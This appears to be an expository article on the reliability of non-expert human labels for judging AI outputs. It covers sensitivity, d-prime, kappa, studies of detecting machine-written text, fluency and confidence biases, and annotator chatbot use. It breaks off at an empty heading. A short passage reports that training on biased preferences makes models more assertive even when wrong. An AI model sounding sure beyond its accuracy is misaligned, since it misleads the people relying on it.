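# Non-expert labels for evaluating AI outputs, and labelling without a gold standard

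## What a label is and how its quality is measured

Human labelling of AI outputs means asking people to judge them, for example whether an answer is correct, whether a reply is harmful, or which of two summaries is better. Developers use the labels to train and test models. The person who judges is an annotator, and what they judge is an item, which can be one answer or a pair of answers. The label is the recorded judgment, such as "faulty" or "sound".

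Many annotators have no professional training in the subject they judge. Companies recruit these non-experts in large numbers through online platforms. *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026) describes such crowdworkers as fast and cheap but of variable quality, and specialists such as doctors and lawyers as good, expensive and scarce. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam, 2022) found that human evaluations of machine-written text varied a great deal, and that others could rarely replicate the results because researchers documented the evaluations poorly.

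The obvious measure of whether cheap labels are good enough, the percentage that are correct, works badly when faults are rare. Researchers in medicine, the psychology of perception and content analysis (the systematic coding of texts) met this problem long before AI researchers did, and most of the measures below come from those fields.

### One annotator and 1,000 answers

Suppose a chatbot has given 1,000 answers, of which 50 are faulty and 950 are sound. An annotator reads them all and flags the ones she thinks are faulty. She flags 70% of the faulty answers and passes 90% of the sound ones.

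| | Truly faulty | Truly sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 35 (caught) | 95 (false alarms) | 130 |
| Passed | 15 (missed) | 855 (correctly passed) | 870 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Her sensitivity, the share of faulty items that she flags, is 35 out of 50, or 70%. Her specificity, the share of sound items that she passes, is 855 out of 950, or 90%. The prevalence of faults is 5%.

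Sensitivity and specificity are calculated down the columns of the table. Someone who receives her labels knows only which answers she flagged and which she passed, so they need the proportions along the rows. The positive predictive value, the share of flagged answers that are faulty, is 35 out of 130, or 27%. The negative predictive value, the share of passed answers that are sound, is 855 out of 870, or 98%.

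So an annotator who sounds fairly competent produces a pile of flags that is nearly three-quarters wrong. The reason is just that 10% of 950 is a bigger number than 70% of 50. If half of the 1,000 answers had been faulty, the same sensitivity and specificity would have made 87.5% of her flags correct; if only ten had been faulty, about 7%. (This arithmetic holds her sensitivity fixed. Real annotators tend to miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare, which makes things worse.)

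Her overall accuracy is 89%, since 890 of her 1,000 labels are correct. Someone who passed every answer without reading any would score 95%. An accuracy figure for a labelling job therefore means little without the prevalence, and it helps to count misses and false alarms separately.

Drawing up this table requires knowing which answers are faulty. A gold label is a label that the organisers treat as correct and score other labels against. To estimate an annotator's sensitivity and specificity, organisers usually mix items with gold labels, called known-answer items, into her work. Only the faulty items can be used to estimate sensitivity, and there may be few of them. A random 100 answers from the example would contain about five faulty ones, and with five, catching four instead of three raises the estimate from 60% to 80%.

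### Discriminability and criterion

Two annotators can differ in sensitivity for different reasons. One may be better at telling faulty answers from sound ones, or she may flag answers more readily and so catch more faults but also raise more false alarms. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied in studies of perception, separates these two causes.

In this theory, each answer gives the annotator an impression of how faulty it is. These impressions form a bell curve for sound answers and another, further to the right, for faulty answers, and the two curves overlap. The annotator flags an answer when her impression exceeds a threshold. The discriminability, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the distance of her threshold from the midpoint between the peaks.

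Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here the hit rate is the sensitivity, and the false-alarm rate is one minus the specificity. The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.50) is 0, z(0.70) is about 0.52 and z(0.10) is about −1.28. For the annotator in the example:

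d′ = 0.52 − (−1.28) ≈ 1.81 (from the unrounded values)

c = −½ (0.52 − 1.28) ≈ 0.38

A d′ of zero means the labeller cannot tell faulty answers from sound ones. A positive c means she leans towards passing answers, and a negative c means she leans towards flagging them.

A d′ of 1.81 is well above the mean of 0.66 in *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026), where participants each judged whether 18 videos were AI-generated or made by people. They separated the two kinds of video weakly, getting 62% right, and had almost no leaning towards either answer (mean c = 0.024). With no leaning and an even mix of faulty and sound answers, a d′ of 1.81 would give about 82% right.

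The remedy depends on which of the two quantities is off. The table below shows the same 1,000 answers with one thing changed at a time, under the theory's assumptions.

| Annotator | Faults caught (of 50) | False alarms (of 950) | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the example (d′ 1.81, c 0.38) | 35 | 95 | 27% |
| Readier to flag (d′ 1.81, c 0) | 41 | 174 | 19% |
| More reluctant to flag (d′ 1.81, c 1) | 23 | 27 | 46% |
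| Better at telling them apart (d′ 2.50, c 0.38) | 40 | 49 | 45% |

Moving the criterion reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. The reluctant annotator's flags are about as trustworthy as those of the more discerning annotator, but the reluctant annotator misses 27 faults, compared with 10 for the more discerning one.

An interface can change either quantity. An instruction such as "when in doubt, flag", or a penalty for false alarms, gives the annotator no new information about the answer, so it should shift her threshold and leave the curves where they are. Putting the source document next to the answer could move the curves apart, because it lets her see faults that she could not see before. In some well-studied cases, only the threshold moved. Stanislaw and Todorov report that instructions to juries about the meaning of "reasonable doubt" change their willingness to convict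 but not their ability to tell guilty defendants from innocent ones. Factory inspectors often catch fewer faulty goods as a shift wears on, usually because their threshold has changed and not because they have become worse at seeing faults.

Training can also change d′ more than the criterion. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), the researchers trained analysts to spot AI-generated images by showing them 50 generated images and only seven real ones. Their d′ rose by 0.36, while the criterion moved 0.12 towards "AI", a shift the researchers could not distinguish from chance. Although the uneven mix could have taught the analysts to say "AI" more often, most of the improvement seems to have come from telling the images apart.

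This kind of check is impossible without gold labels. Eckman and colleagues describe an experiment with five designs of the same labelling task, in which the share of posts labelled as offensive ranged from 52% to 59% across the designs. The shares alone cannot show whether the design changed the annotators' discernment or their threshold.

Separating d′ from c also requires assuming that both curves are normal and equally wide. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that testing this requires graded ratings, such as a scale from "certainly sound" to "certainly faulty", rather than plain yes/no labels. They consider equal width the shakier assumption. It may well fail for AI answers, whose faults range from glaring to nearly invisible, and d′ will then change when the annotator's criterion moves, even if her skill stays the same. Small samples can also make z infinite. For example, if she catches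 all ten of ten known faults, her hit rate is 1. A common fix adds half a hit and one extra item, which gives 10.5 out of 11, and does the same for false alarms.

### Agreement is not accuracy

Often the organisers have no gold labels, so they give the same items to two or more annotators and report how well the labels match. This measures agreement, which is easy to mistake for accuracy. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, treat agreement as a precondition for accuracy, because if annotators are inconsistent, either some of them are wrong or the labelling scheme does not suit the material. Annotators who agree can still all be wrong if they share a prejudice.

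The raw percentage is misleading even as a measure of consistency. Suppose two annotators each flag 25 of the 1,000 answers as faulty, but never the same answer. They disagree on 50 answers and agree on the other 950, so their agreement is 95% even though they haven't agreed on a single fault.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by asking how much agreement chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

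If each annotator flagged 2.5% of the items at random, both would pass an item with probability 0.975 × 0.975 and both would flag it with probability 0.025 × 0.025. They would therefore be expected to agree on 95.125% of the items, slightly more than the 95% observed. Kappa is (0.95 − 0.95125) / 0.04875, or about −0.026. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

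Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement. As Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it,

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Alpha calculates expected disagreement from the pooled labels of all annotators, whereas kappa uses each annotator's own rate of flagging. In the example, the observed disagreement is 5% and the expected disagreement is about 4.88%, so alpha is about −0.025. The two coefficients rarely differ by much when there are two annotators and two labels. Alpha has the advantage of also working with any number of annotators, with missing labels, and with graded scales on which small differences should count less than large ones.

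If the 50 answers the two annotators flagged between them are exactly the 50 faulty ones, neither has raised a false alarm and each is right on 97.5% of the items, but their kappa is still below zero. If both instead flag the same 25 sound answers and nothing else, their kappa is 1 even though they have missed every fault.

Kappa also depends on prevalence. If two annotators each have the earlier sensitivity of 70% and specificity of 90%, and their errors are independent, their expected kappa on the 1,000 answers with 50 faults is about 0.15. If half the answers were faulty, it would be about 0.38 with the same annotator skill. Artstein and Poesio defend this behaviour. They argue that when one label is very common, people can reach high agreement by assigning it indiscriminately, so the proper test is whether they agree on the rare label. That seems right, but the dependence on prevalence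 makes it hard to compare kappas from different datasets.

Something similar probably explains a result in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), where pairs of scientists judged individual points from peer reviews of research papers. They agreed on whether a point was correct 84.7% of the time for points by human reviewers and 87.6% for points by AI reviewers. Kappa was 0.12 for the human reviewers' points and 0.47 for the AI reviewers'. Gwet's AC1, which models chance agreement differently, was 0.81 and 0.84 for the same labels.

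Fields differ in how high an agreement coefficient they require, and Artstein and Poesio call the choice of an adequate level "little more than a black art". Content analysts have tended to treat values above 0.8 as good and values between 0.67 and 0.8 as enough for tentative conclusions, while medical researchers often accept 0.4.

Agreement can also be low simply because annotators apply different thresholds. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people scored 168 images, and any two of them gave the same score only 57.6% of the time on average. Their mean scores ran from 0.82 to 1.26, so some were stricter than others. An automatic judge agreed with each of them about as well as they agreed with one another, and the paper concludes that replacing the judge with a fifth person would not make the measurement more reliable. That conclusion is fair, but the agreement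 figures don't show whether the four people or the judge scored the images correctly.

### Whether a right answer exists

What one can measure depends on the kind of question the annotators are answering. There are three situations to keep apart.

Researchers sometimes know the gold label. For example, when they show people a mixture of photographs and AI-generated images, they know which images came from a generator, so they can count hits and false alarms directly and obtain every quantity in the 1,000-answer table.

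In other cases a right answer exists, but nobody has it, or it is too expensive to obtain for every item. Suppose an AI-written peer review objects that a paper used the wrong statistical test. The objection is either correct or incorrect, but checking it takes a specialist some time, and specialists may still disagree. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, scientists disagreed about the correctness of roughly one AI-written point in eight. Sensitivity and specificity are still meaningful here, but they have to be estimated, either from expert checks on a sample of items or with a statistical model such as Dawid and Skene's (1979), which estimates the true labels and each annotator's error rates together.

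For other questions no single right answer exists. If a chatbot tells a user "You're being ridiculous", is that offensive? Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, use this sentence to illustrate how two people can give opposite labels, each consistently and each by a standard they would defend on reflection. They express the difference in symbols. Where there is one truth, every item j has a true label μ_j, and all departures from it are error. Where there isn't, each annotator i has a truth of their own:

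μ_ij = μ_j + δ_ij

The term μ_j is the reading of item j that people broadly share, and δ_ij is the stable difference in how annotator i reads it. An annotator can still give a label that is wrong by their own standard, for example by failing to notice sarcasm that they would find offensive. But until someone decides whose judgment counts, there is no true label of "offensive" to compare against, so sensitivity cannot be computed. One alternative is to keep the full distribution of labels for the item, known as a soft label.

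A majority vote on the statistical objection estimates a fact and may be mistaken, while a vote on the chatbot's remark mainly reflects who was on the panel. Eckman and colleagues give the example of posts hostile to gay people, which a mostly straight group of annotators may rate as safe even though the posts harm the people they target.

It isn't always obvious whether annotators disagree because a task is subjective or because some of them made mistakes. Annotators can check a summary against its source, sentence by sentence, and much of the disagreement about its accuracy will come from those who skipped the checking. Eckman and colleagues therefore seem too quick to list "Is this summary accurate?" among the tasks that tend to be subjective, alongside the question of which of two responses is better. But careful readers of the same source may never agree on whether the summary left out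 something important.

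## How accurately untrained people judge AI outputs

Researchers have asked untrained people to say whether a machine wrote a text, find the errors in it, or say which of two texts they prefer. Being good at one of these tasks doesn't make a person good at the others. Someone can recognise a chatbot's style without noticing a wrong date, or notice the wrong date and still like that answer better. Experimenters have ready-made gold labels only for authorship.

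### Cheap labels for simple language tasks

Most of the older evidence comes from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where people did small tasks for a few cents each. *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (Snow, O'Connor and colleagues, 2008) compared Mechanical Turk workers with expert annotators on five language tasks. The workers judged which emotions a text expressed, how similar two words were, whether one sentence followed from another, in what order events happened, and which sense a word had in context. Their labels agreed closely with the experts' on all five tasks.

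The tasks in *Cheap and Fast* suit people without training because the items are short and anyone who knows the language can judge them without looking anything up. Anyone who reads "she sat on the bank and watched the river" knows which kind of bank it is. A page of advice on combining two medicines has none of these properties, so the paper gives little reason to trust a crowdworker's verdict on it.

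Researchers nonetheless used the same workforce to evaluate machine-written text. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) warned that the studies supporting the use of crowdworkers to judge translations had tested older systems, and that their findings might not hold for better ones. Gehrmann and colleagues cite a study from the same year in which crowdworkers could judge some aspects of text quality but found it very hard to tell whether a text was useful and free of repetition. They also report that researchers moved from crowdsourcing platforms to English teachers and trained evaluators as generated text improved.

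### Telling machine text from human text

In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) gave 780 Mechanical Turk workers five passages each, all stories, local news articles or recipes. People wrote some of the passages, and GPT-2 or GPT-3, two early OpenAI language models, generated the rest. The workers rated each passage on a four-point scale from "definitely human-written" to "definitely machine-generated". Those who saw GPT-2's texts were right 57.9% of the time, and those who saw GPT-3's were right 49.9% of the time, no better than chance. The researchers had already excluded people whose explanations were vague, copied or inconsistent with their ratings (almost a fifth of participants across their experiments), so carelessness is unlikely to fully explain the low accuracy.

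About two-thirds of the workers' guesses in the GPT-3 experiments were "human", although half the texts came from the model. The workers chose one of the "definitely" options about half the time with either model, so they didn't seem to notice that the task had become harder.

Clark and colleagues then tried three kinds of brief training on another 1,170 workers. Some read advice to look for repetition and factual mistakes and not to rely on grammar, spelling or style. Others practised on three texts and saw the right answers with explanations. The rest practised on three pairs, each made up of a human and a machine text that began from the same prompt. The table gives averages over the stories, news and recipes. The last three columns are calculated from the published hit rates and shares of "human" guesses, and a positive c means that workers leaned towards guessing "human".

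| Training before the task | Machine texts caught | Human texts called machine | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 35% | 0.02 | 0.37 |
| Written advice | 39% | 35% | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| Three practice texts | 50% | 39% | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| Three practice pairs | 50% | 45% | 0.13 | 0.06 |

Practice on pairs of texts mainly made people more likely to answer "machine". Practice on single texts also helped them get slightly better at telling human from machine writing, and it was the only training that significantly improved overall accuracy, to 55%. The improvement was not significant for stories, news or recipes taken separately.

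Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, found that some people can still do this task very well. They hired nine native English speakers and gave each of them 60 non-fiction articles. Thirty came from American newspapers and magazines, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote the other thirty to the same titles. Each annotator labelled every article, rated their confidence and wrote a paragraph of explanation, all without training or feedback.

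Four of the nine people didn't use language models at all, or didn't use them for writing. They flagged 56.7% of the AI articles as AI-generated, but also about 52% of the human ones, a d′ of about 0.1. The other five often used language models for writing and editing. They flagged 92.7% of the AI articles and about 4% of the human ones, a d′ of more than 3. The four non-experts were nearly as confident as the five frequent users, averaging 4.03 out of 5 compared with 4.39.

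Nine people is a small sample. The researchers started with five annotators of varied backgrounds, one of whom did almost perfectly. They then recruited four more people with backgrounds like that person's, and all four did about as well on the same articles, so the first person's score is very unlikely to have been luck. But these freelancers, who work with text for a living, may differ from other people in more than their use of chatbots.

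The five then judged four more batches, which included articles by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-pro and articles rewritten to avoid detection. Their majority vote was wrong on one of 300 articles. Individual annotators were much less consistent. One caught at least 87% of the AI articles in the first three batches, but only 17% of o1-pro's articles and none of those put through a further step to make them sound human. This annotator had relied too much on signs of informality. Another wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in the Claude batch. So the skill can fail suddenly when a new model writes differently, and all the models in this experiment date from 2024.

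Their explanations suggest that the frequent users had learned which words chatbots overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial", while the non-experts treated any fancy word as a sign of AI. The non-experts also took a neutral tone as a sign of AI, and expected people to write more grammatically than machines, when the opposite is true. Some of Clark and colleagues' workers had made the same assumption about grammar four years earlier. Knowing these signs would not help anyone find a false statement, since an article can be obviously machine-written and entirely accurate.

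### Rating quality and finding errors

Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021), in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, had three Mechanical Turk workers rate each of 400 short stories, 200 by people and 200 by GPT-2, from 1 to 5 for grammar, coherence, relevance to the prompt and enjoyment. Three English teachers also rated all 400. There were no gold labels, but the researchers assumed that the human stories should score higher, which was reasonable because GPT-2's stories often strayed from the prompt.

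The table shows how many points higher the human stories scored on average. The first row gives ranges because the workers rated the human stories on three different days.

| Raters | Coherence | Relevance | Enjoyment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers who saw one kind of story | 0.10 to 0.29 | 0.02 to 0.27 | −0.05 to 0.31 |
| Workers who saw both kinds side by side | 0.44 | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Teachers | 0.65 | 1.28 | 0.73 |

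When each worker saw only human stories or only machine stories, the two kinds got similar scores. When workers saw a human and a machine story together, the gap between the scores grew to about two-thirds of the teachers' gap. Much of the workers' apparent inability to tell the stories apart therefore came from how they used the scale, since a worker who sees only rambling stories has no reason to think that a rambling story deserves a 2. The teachers had less of this problem because they had rated all the human stories a week before they saw GPT-2's. They reported needing 10 to 20 stories to settle on a standard, while most workers rated only one or two. The comparison between teachers and workers thus mixes expertise with practice, and probably makes expertise look more important than it was.

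Many workers also barely read the stories. The platform's timer was misleading because people opened several tasks at once, so the researchers measured the time between one submission and the next. One worker with a reported average of 360 seconds per story had a median of 13 seconds between submissions. On average, 42% of the ratings came from workers whose median was below 40 seconds, although the researchers had admitted only people with good records on the platform. The teachers averaged 70 seconds on a human story and 87 on a GPT-2 story, because they tried to work out what the strange passages were meant to say. The workers averaged 135 seconds on human stories and 92 on GPT-2 stories.

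Rating 200 stories cost $144 on Mechanical Turk and $187.50 with the teachers, so the savings were small. But the teachers weren't a gold standard either. On GPT-2's stories, their agreement (alpha) was 0.54 for relevance and only 0.17 for coherence. When two of them went back to the stories they had disagreed about most, one contradicted their own earlier rating about 20% of the time.

Judging a translation is closer to true error-finding, because a bilingual reader can check it against the original. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) examined translations of news articles from English to German and from Chinese to English. Each language pair had ten complete translations, two or three by human translators and the rest by machines. Professional translators marked up to five errors in each segment of text and gave each error a category and a severity. A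 major error usually counted as 5 penalty points and a minor one as 1. The study used these scores as its standard and compared other ratings with them.

They also had crowdworkers and a separate group of professionals score the same segments from 0 to 6. These professionals placed every human translation above every machine translation. The crowdworkers placed the two human translations from Chinese second and seventh out of ten, and the three from English first, second and fifth. The crowdworkers also gave higher scores and distinguished less between translations. For English to German, their averages for the ten translations ran from 4.85 to 5.31, while the professionals' averages ran from 3.32 to 5.16. Some of the difference may come from the number of ratings, since three professionals but only one crowdworker scored each segment. Averaging more ratings would make the crowdworkers' rankings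 more stable, but it wouldn't make their scores less generous.

Professional experience does not guarantee a sensible ranking. The translation competition that supplied the texts had run its own English-to-German evaluation, in which researchers and translators placed one of the three human translations last. Those raters gave a single overall score, whereas Freitag and colleagues' professionals had to mark each error, which may partly explain why their labels were better.

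Medical answers are harder to judge because the reader usually has nothing to check them against. In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) showed 300 people answers to medical questions, some by doctors and some by a language model. Physicians had sorted the model's answers by accuracy. Participants rated even the inaccurate ones about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' answers.

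None of these rating studies measured sensitivity or specificity, because the raters scored items rather than marking them as faulty or sound. Wen and colleagues (2024) counted wrong approvals for reading questions and computer code, but their annotators worked under time pressure, which the next section covers.

### Why fluent answers pass as correct

Readers can quickly tell whether a text is grammatical, well organised and confident. Checking whether it is true takes longer and may require a source or knowledge they lack, so they treat those qualities as evidence of accuracy. This is often sensible, because a writer who is careless about spelling may well be careless about facts, and early machine translations tended to be both clumsy and wrong.

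An annotator who judges answers by their fluency can get worse at detecting faults when the model improves. Suppose she flags every awkward answer and passes every smooth one. With an old model, 70% of the faulty answers and 10% of the sound ones are awkward, so she has a sensitivity of 70%, a specificity of 90% and a d′ of 1.81. A newer model makes fewer mistakes, but its faulty answers read as smoothly as its sound ones, and only 10% of each are awkward. If she follows the same rule, her specificity is still 90%, but her sensitivity falls to 10% and her d′ to zero, which means her labels no longer help to distinguish faulty answers from sound ones.

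Clark and colleagues analysed 150 of the reasons workers gave for guessing that a person or GPT-3 had written a text. Nearly half of the features mentioned concerned form, such as grammar, spelling and style, and a quarter concerned what the text meant. Workers also drew opposite conclusions from the same features, with some taking a spelling mistake as proof of a human author and others as proof of a machine. After practice with three example texts, the share of reasons about meaning doubled to 50%, but accuracy rose by only about five points. Paying attention to content is evidently not enough if readers don't know what to look for.

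Freitag and colleagues found that in the Chinese-to-English machine translation the professionals rated best, accuracy errors accounted for an average of 3.71 penalty points per segment and fluency errors for 1.31. An English reader who doesn't look at the Chinese would notice the fluency errors but have little chance of noticing the accuracy errors.

Confidence has a similar effect. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, instructed language models to answer more or less assertively and asked crowdworkers to mark the errors. The workers reported fewer factual errors in assertive answers than expected from the researchers' own checks. Readers have a higher threshold for flagging an error when an answer sounds sure, even though an assertive tone adopted on instruction is no evidence of accuracy. The workers were explicitly looking for mistakes, so asking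 people to concentrate on accuracy doesn't remove the effect.

A longer answer often contains more useful information, but it also contains more claims to check, so a reader with limited time checks a smaller share of them. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors vote between answers from two unnamed chatbots. *Does Style Matter?*, a 2024 analysis by its operators, found that length influenced votes more than any other style feature they measured. Votes record preferences, so this doesn't show that visitors thought longer answers were more accurate, but it does mean that a developer can win votes with longer answers that are no more correct.

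These habits matter more when developers train a model on the labels. If annotators prefer assertive answers whether or not the answers are right, training makes the model more assertive, even when it is wrong. Hosking and colleagues reported preliminary evidence of this effect. The change also makes assertiveness a less reliable sign that an answer is right.

### When lay readers and experts prefer different texts

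In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) recruited 28 trained writers, nearly all from American master's programmes in creative writing, and asked them to imitate 50 well-known authors in passages of 200 to 450 words. Three language models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, did the same using identical written instructions and sample excerpts. The 28 writers and 131 college-educated lay people from Britain and the United States then compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which. Three writers and five lay people judged each pair, and the majority decided. No writer judged their own work.

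The writers preferred the human passage in 82.7% of the 150 pairs, and the lay judges in 44.0%. After the researchers further trained, or fine-tuned, GPT-4o on the complete works of 30 of the authors, the writers preferred the AI passage in 62.2% of 90 pairs and the lay judges in 68.9%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

The claim in the paper's abstract that lay judges consistently preferred AI writing is too strong. With 150 pairs, the 44% result is compatible with a true rate of about 36% to 52%, so lay judges may have had no preference between the human passages and those from models without extra training. They clearly preferred AI writing only when it came from the fine-tuned models.

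Lay judges said they chose a passage because it "flows well" or was easier to follow. The trained writers discussed the narrator's point of view, imagery and sentence structure, and more often pointed to particular lines. One lay judge complained that the sentences were unbearably long in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, a novelist known for very long sentences.

Whether that judge made a mistake depends on the question. A reader who dislikes long sentences can reasonably mark a passage down for them when asked which is better written, but not when asked which is closer to Wallace, because long sentences make a passage more like his. Chakrabarty and Dhillon also asked about closeness, with the original passage on the screen. For the models without extra training, the writers chose the human imitation in 72.0% of pairs, and the lay judges did so in 52.7%. Here the lay judges probably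 missed what the writers saw, although the only evidence for this is the writers' own majority vote.

The writers agreed with one another about writing quality more than the lay judges did, with kappa values of 0.41 to 0.67 against 0.07 to 0.22. This does not establish that their judgements were right. People who have spent years in similar writing programmes learn to admire similar things, so they would agree whether or not those things make writing good. Experts can also fall short of their own standard. One writer, after learning that an AI had produced a passage they preferred, said they had been looking mainly for readability and worried that they had chosen the easier passage over the more original one.

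When a lay user and an expert prefer different chatbot answers, the user may have made a mistake or may want something different. Suppose a user prefers the smoother of two answers about a visa application, but that answer gives the wrong deadline. If she would change her mind on learning of the error, her label was wrong by her own standard. If she would still prefer the answer because she only wanted a rough idea of the process, she and the expert want different things. Her recorded choice is the same in both cases. Lay preferences between answers that make factual claims are therefore likely to contain many undetected errors, while lay preferences between literary passages probably contain more real differences of taste. When the text is for ordinary readers, it isn't obvious that the expert's taste should decide.

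AI laboratories have trained models on large numbers of such preferences, and their annotators often disagree. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, after a screening test, to rank answers from InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Pairs of contractors agreed on which of two answers was better about 73% of the time, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reported that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the company's crowdworkers about 63% of the time.

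Tossing coins would produce 50% agreement, so these figures correspond to kappas of roughly 0.45 and 0.26. They can also be turned into an accuracy, on the assumption that every pair has one better answer and that each person finds it independently with the same probability p. Two people then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

If annotators make errors independently and every pair has a better answer, 73% agreement between two annotators implies that each is right about 84% of the time, and 63% agreement implies about 75%. Neither assumption is safe. If annotators share a bias towards confident answers, their errors are not independent and their true accuracy is lower than these estimates. If some pairs have no better answer, some of the disagreement isn't error. Agreement figures alone can't show which of these problems a dataset has, and a developer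 who raises agreement by choosing like-minded annotators may only have made it harder to see that some pairs have no better answer.

### Annotators who use chatbots, and the end of Mechanical Turk

The findings about unaided human judgment all assume that the annotators did not use language models. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid Mechanical Turk workers to summarise research paper abstracts. Using keystroke records and a classifier for machine-written text, they estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model.

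The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) generalised the estimate of 33% to 46% into a claim that nearly half the platform's workers were using AI. The experiment covered a single writing task, the sort of work where a chatbot saves the most effort. A chatbot saves less effort when the worker only has to click "faulty" or "sound", at least if the answer being judged is short. But a click leaves no text for a classifier to examine, so chatbot use would be much harder to detect. The estimate does not transfer directly to labelling jobs, but there is no good reason to assume that the figure for them is zero.

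If annotators pass on a chatbot's opinion, they agree more often, which partly hides the damage. Suppose 40% of them consult the same model. In 16% of pairs, both labels then come from that model, so the annotators agree even when it is wrong. An organiser who relies on agreement would think that the labels had improved. The labels are also no longer an independent check on AI outputs, which was the reason for paying people.

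The experiments by Snow, Clark, Karpinska and Freitag and their colleagues all predate ChatGPT, so their results are little affected by annotators using chatbots. They describe people working by themselves, but an organiser who hires anonymous online workers today may get labels made with a chatbot's help. Russell and colleagues required a written explanation for every label, partly to make sure that annotators read the articles. This makes it harder to skip the reading, although a chatbot can now write a plausible explanation too.

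Amazon stopped accepting new Mechanical Turk customers on 30 July 2026, and its *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026) says the marketplace closed permanently on 30 September. Mechanical Turk workers are also no longer available through SageMaker Ground Truth or Amazon Augmented AI, two Amazon services for ordering labels and human reviews. According to The Next Web, an organiser of the workers said the platform had been declining for years as people moved to competitors, which now include Scale AI, Mercor and Prolific. The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"* says AI laboratories tend to use specialised vendors with vetted experts.

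As a result, nobody can repeat the older experiments with the same pool of workers, and the results depended on the pool. Karpinska and colleagues ran one rating task on three different days with identical entry requirements. On two of the days alpha for grammar was about 0.2, and on the other it was slightly below zero. Workers from countries where English is not the main language gave the same stories lower scores for coherence and relevance. Because results varied this much by day and country on a single platform, a rate measured on Mechanical Turk in 2021 is a poor predictor of how a vetted panel would perform in 2026. The panel could do much better, or it could do worse if its members rely on chatbots, and agreement figures would not reveal that problem.

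Lay judges' explanations generalise across studies better than their error rates do. Chakrabarty and Dhillon recruited lay judges on Prolific for a different task, five years after Clark and colleagues' experiment, and the judges still talked mostly about how easily the text read. An organiser who wants to know how often a new group of annotators misses faults will have to measure it, using known-answer items written by the model they will judge.

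## What time limits do to labels

Most of the annotators described so far worked at their own pace. Labels cost less when people work faster, so organisers sometimes limit the time for each item. People usually make more mistakes when they hurry, which psychologists call the speed–accuracy trade-off. The loss of accuracy varies greatly between tasks, and a deadline can cause misses, false alarms or both.

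### How a deadline causes errors

Psychologists often model a decision as a gradual build-up of evidence. Each moment an annotator looks at an item, she gets a small, noisy hint that it is faulty or sound. The hints add up, and she answers "faulty" when the total reaches an upper limit or "sound" when it reaches a lower one. If she sets the limits closer together, she answers faster but makes more mistakes, because chance is more likely to carry the total to the wrong limit.

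A deadline can stop this process before she has reached either limit. In the simplest version of the model, evidence arrives at a steady rate v, upwards for faulty items and downwards for sound ones, with noise that has a standard deviation of s after one second. After t seconds the average totals for faulty and sound items are 2vt apart, and the noise has grown to s√t. Discriminability is the distance divided by the noise:

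d′ = 2vt / (s√t) = (2v/s) √t

Halving the time therefore divides d′ by about 1.4. The formula fails at long times, because d′ levels off once the annotator has taken in everything she can get from the item.

The deadline can also shift the criterion, c, because an annotator who is still undecided when time runs out has to answer anyway. The criterion rises if she passes every output in which she hasn't yet found a fault, and falls if she follows instructions to flag whatever she is unsure about. Some interfaces automatically record a missing response as "sound".

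The table shows what could happen if the annotator from the 1,000-answer example normally needs a minute per answer but now gets 30 seconds.

| Effect of the deadline | Faults caught (of 50) | False alarms (of 950) | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (d′ 1.81, c 0.38) | 35 | 95 | 27% |
| Lower d′ only (d′ 1.28, c 0.38) | 30 | 147 | 17% |
| Higher criterion only (d′ 1.81, c 1) | 23 | 27 | 46% |
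| Both (d′ 1.28, c 1) | 18 | 48 | 27% |

If both change, her flags are exactly as reliable as before, but she misses 32 faults instead of 15. An organiser who double-checks only the flagged answers would conclude that the deadline had done no harm.

The square-root rule also assumes that evidence is spread evenly through the item, which is roughly true of a photograph but often false of a text. For example, a labeller who runs out of time in the third paragraph won't see a wrong date in the last one.

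### A tenth of a second per image

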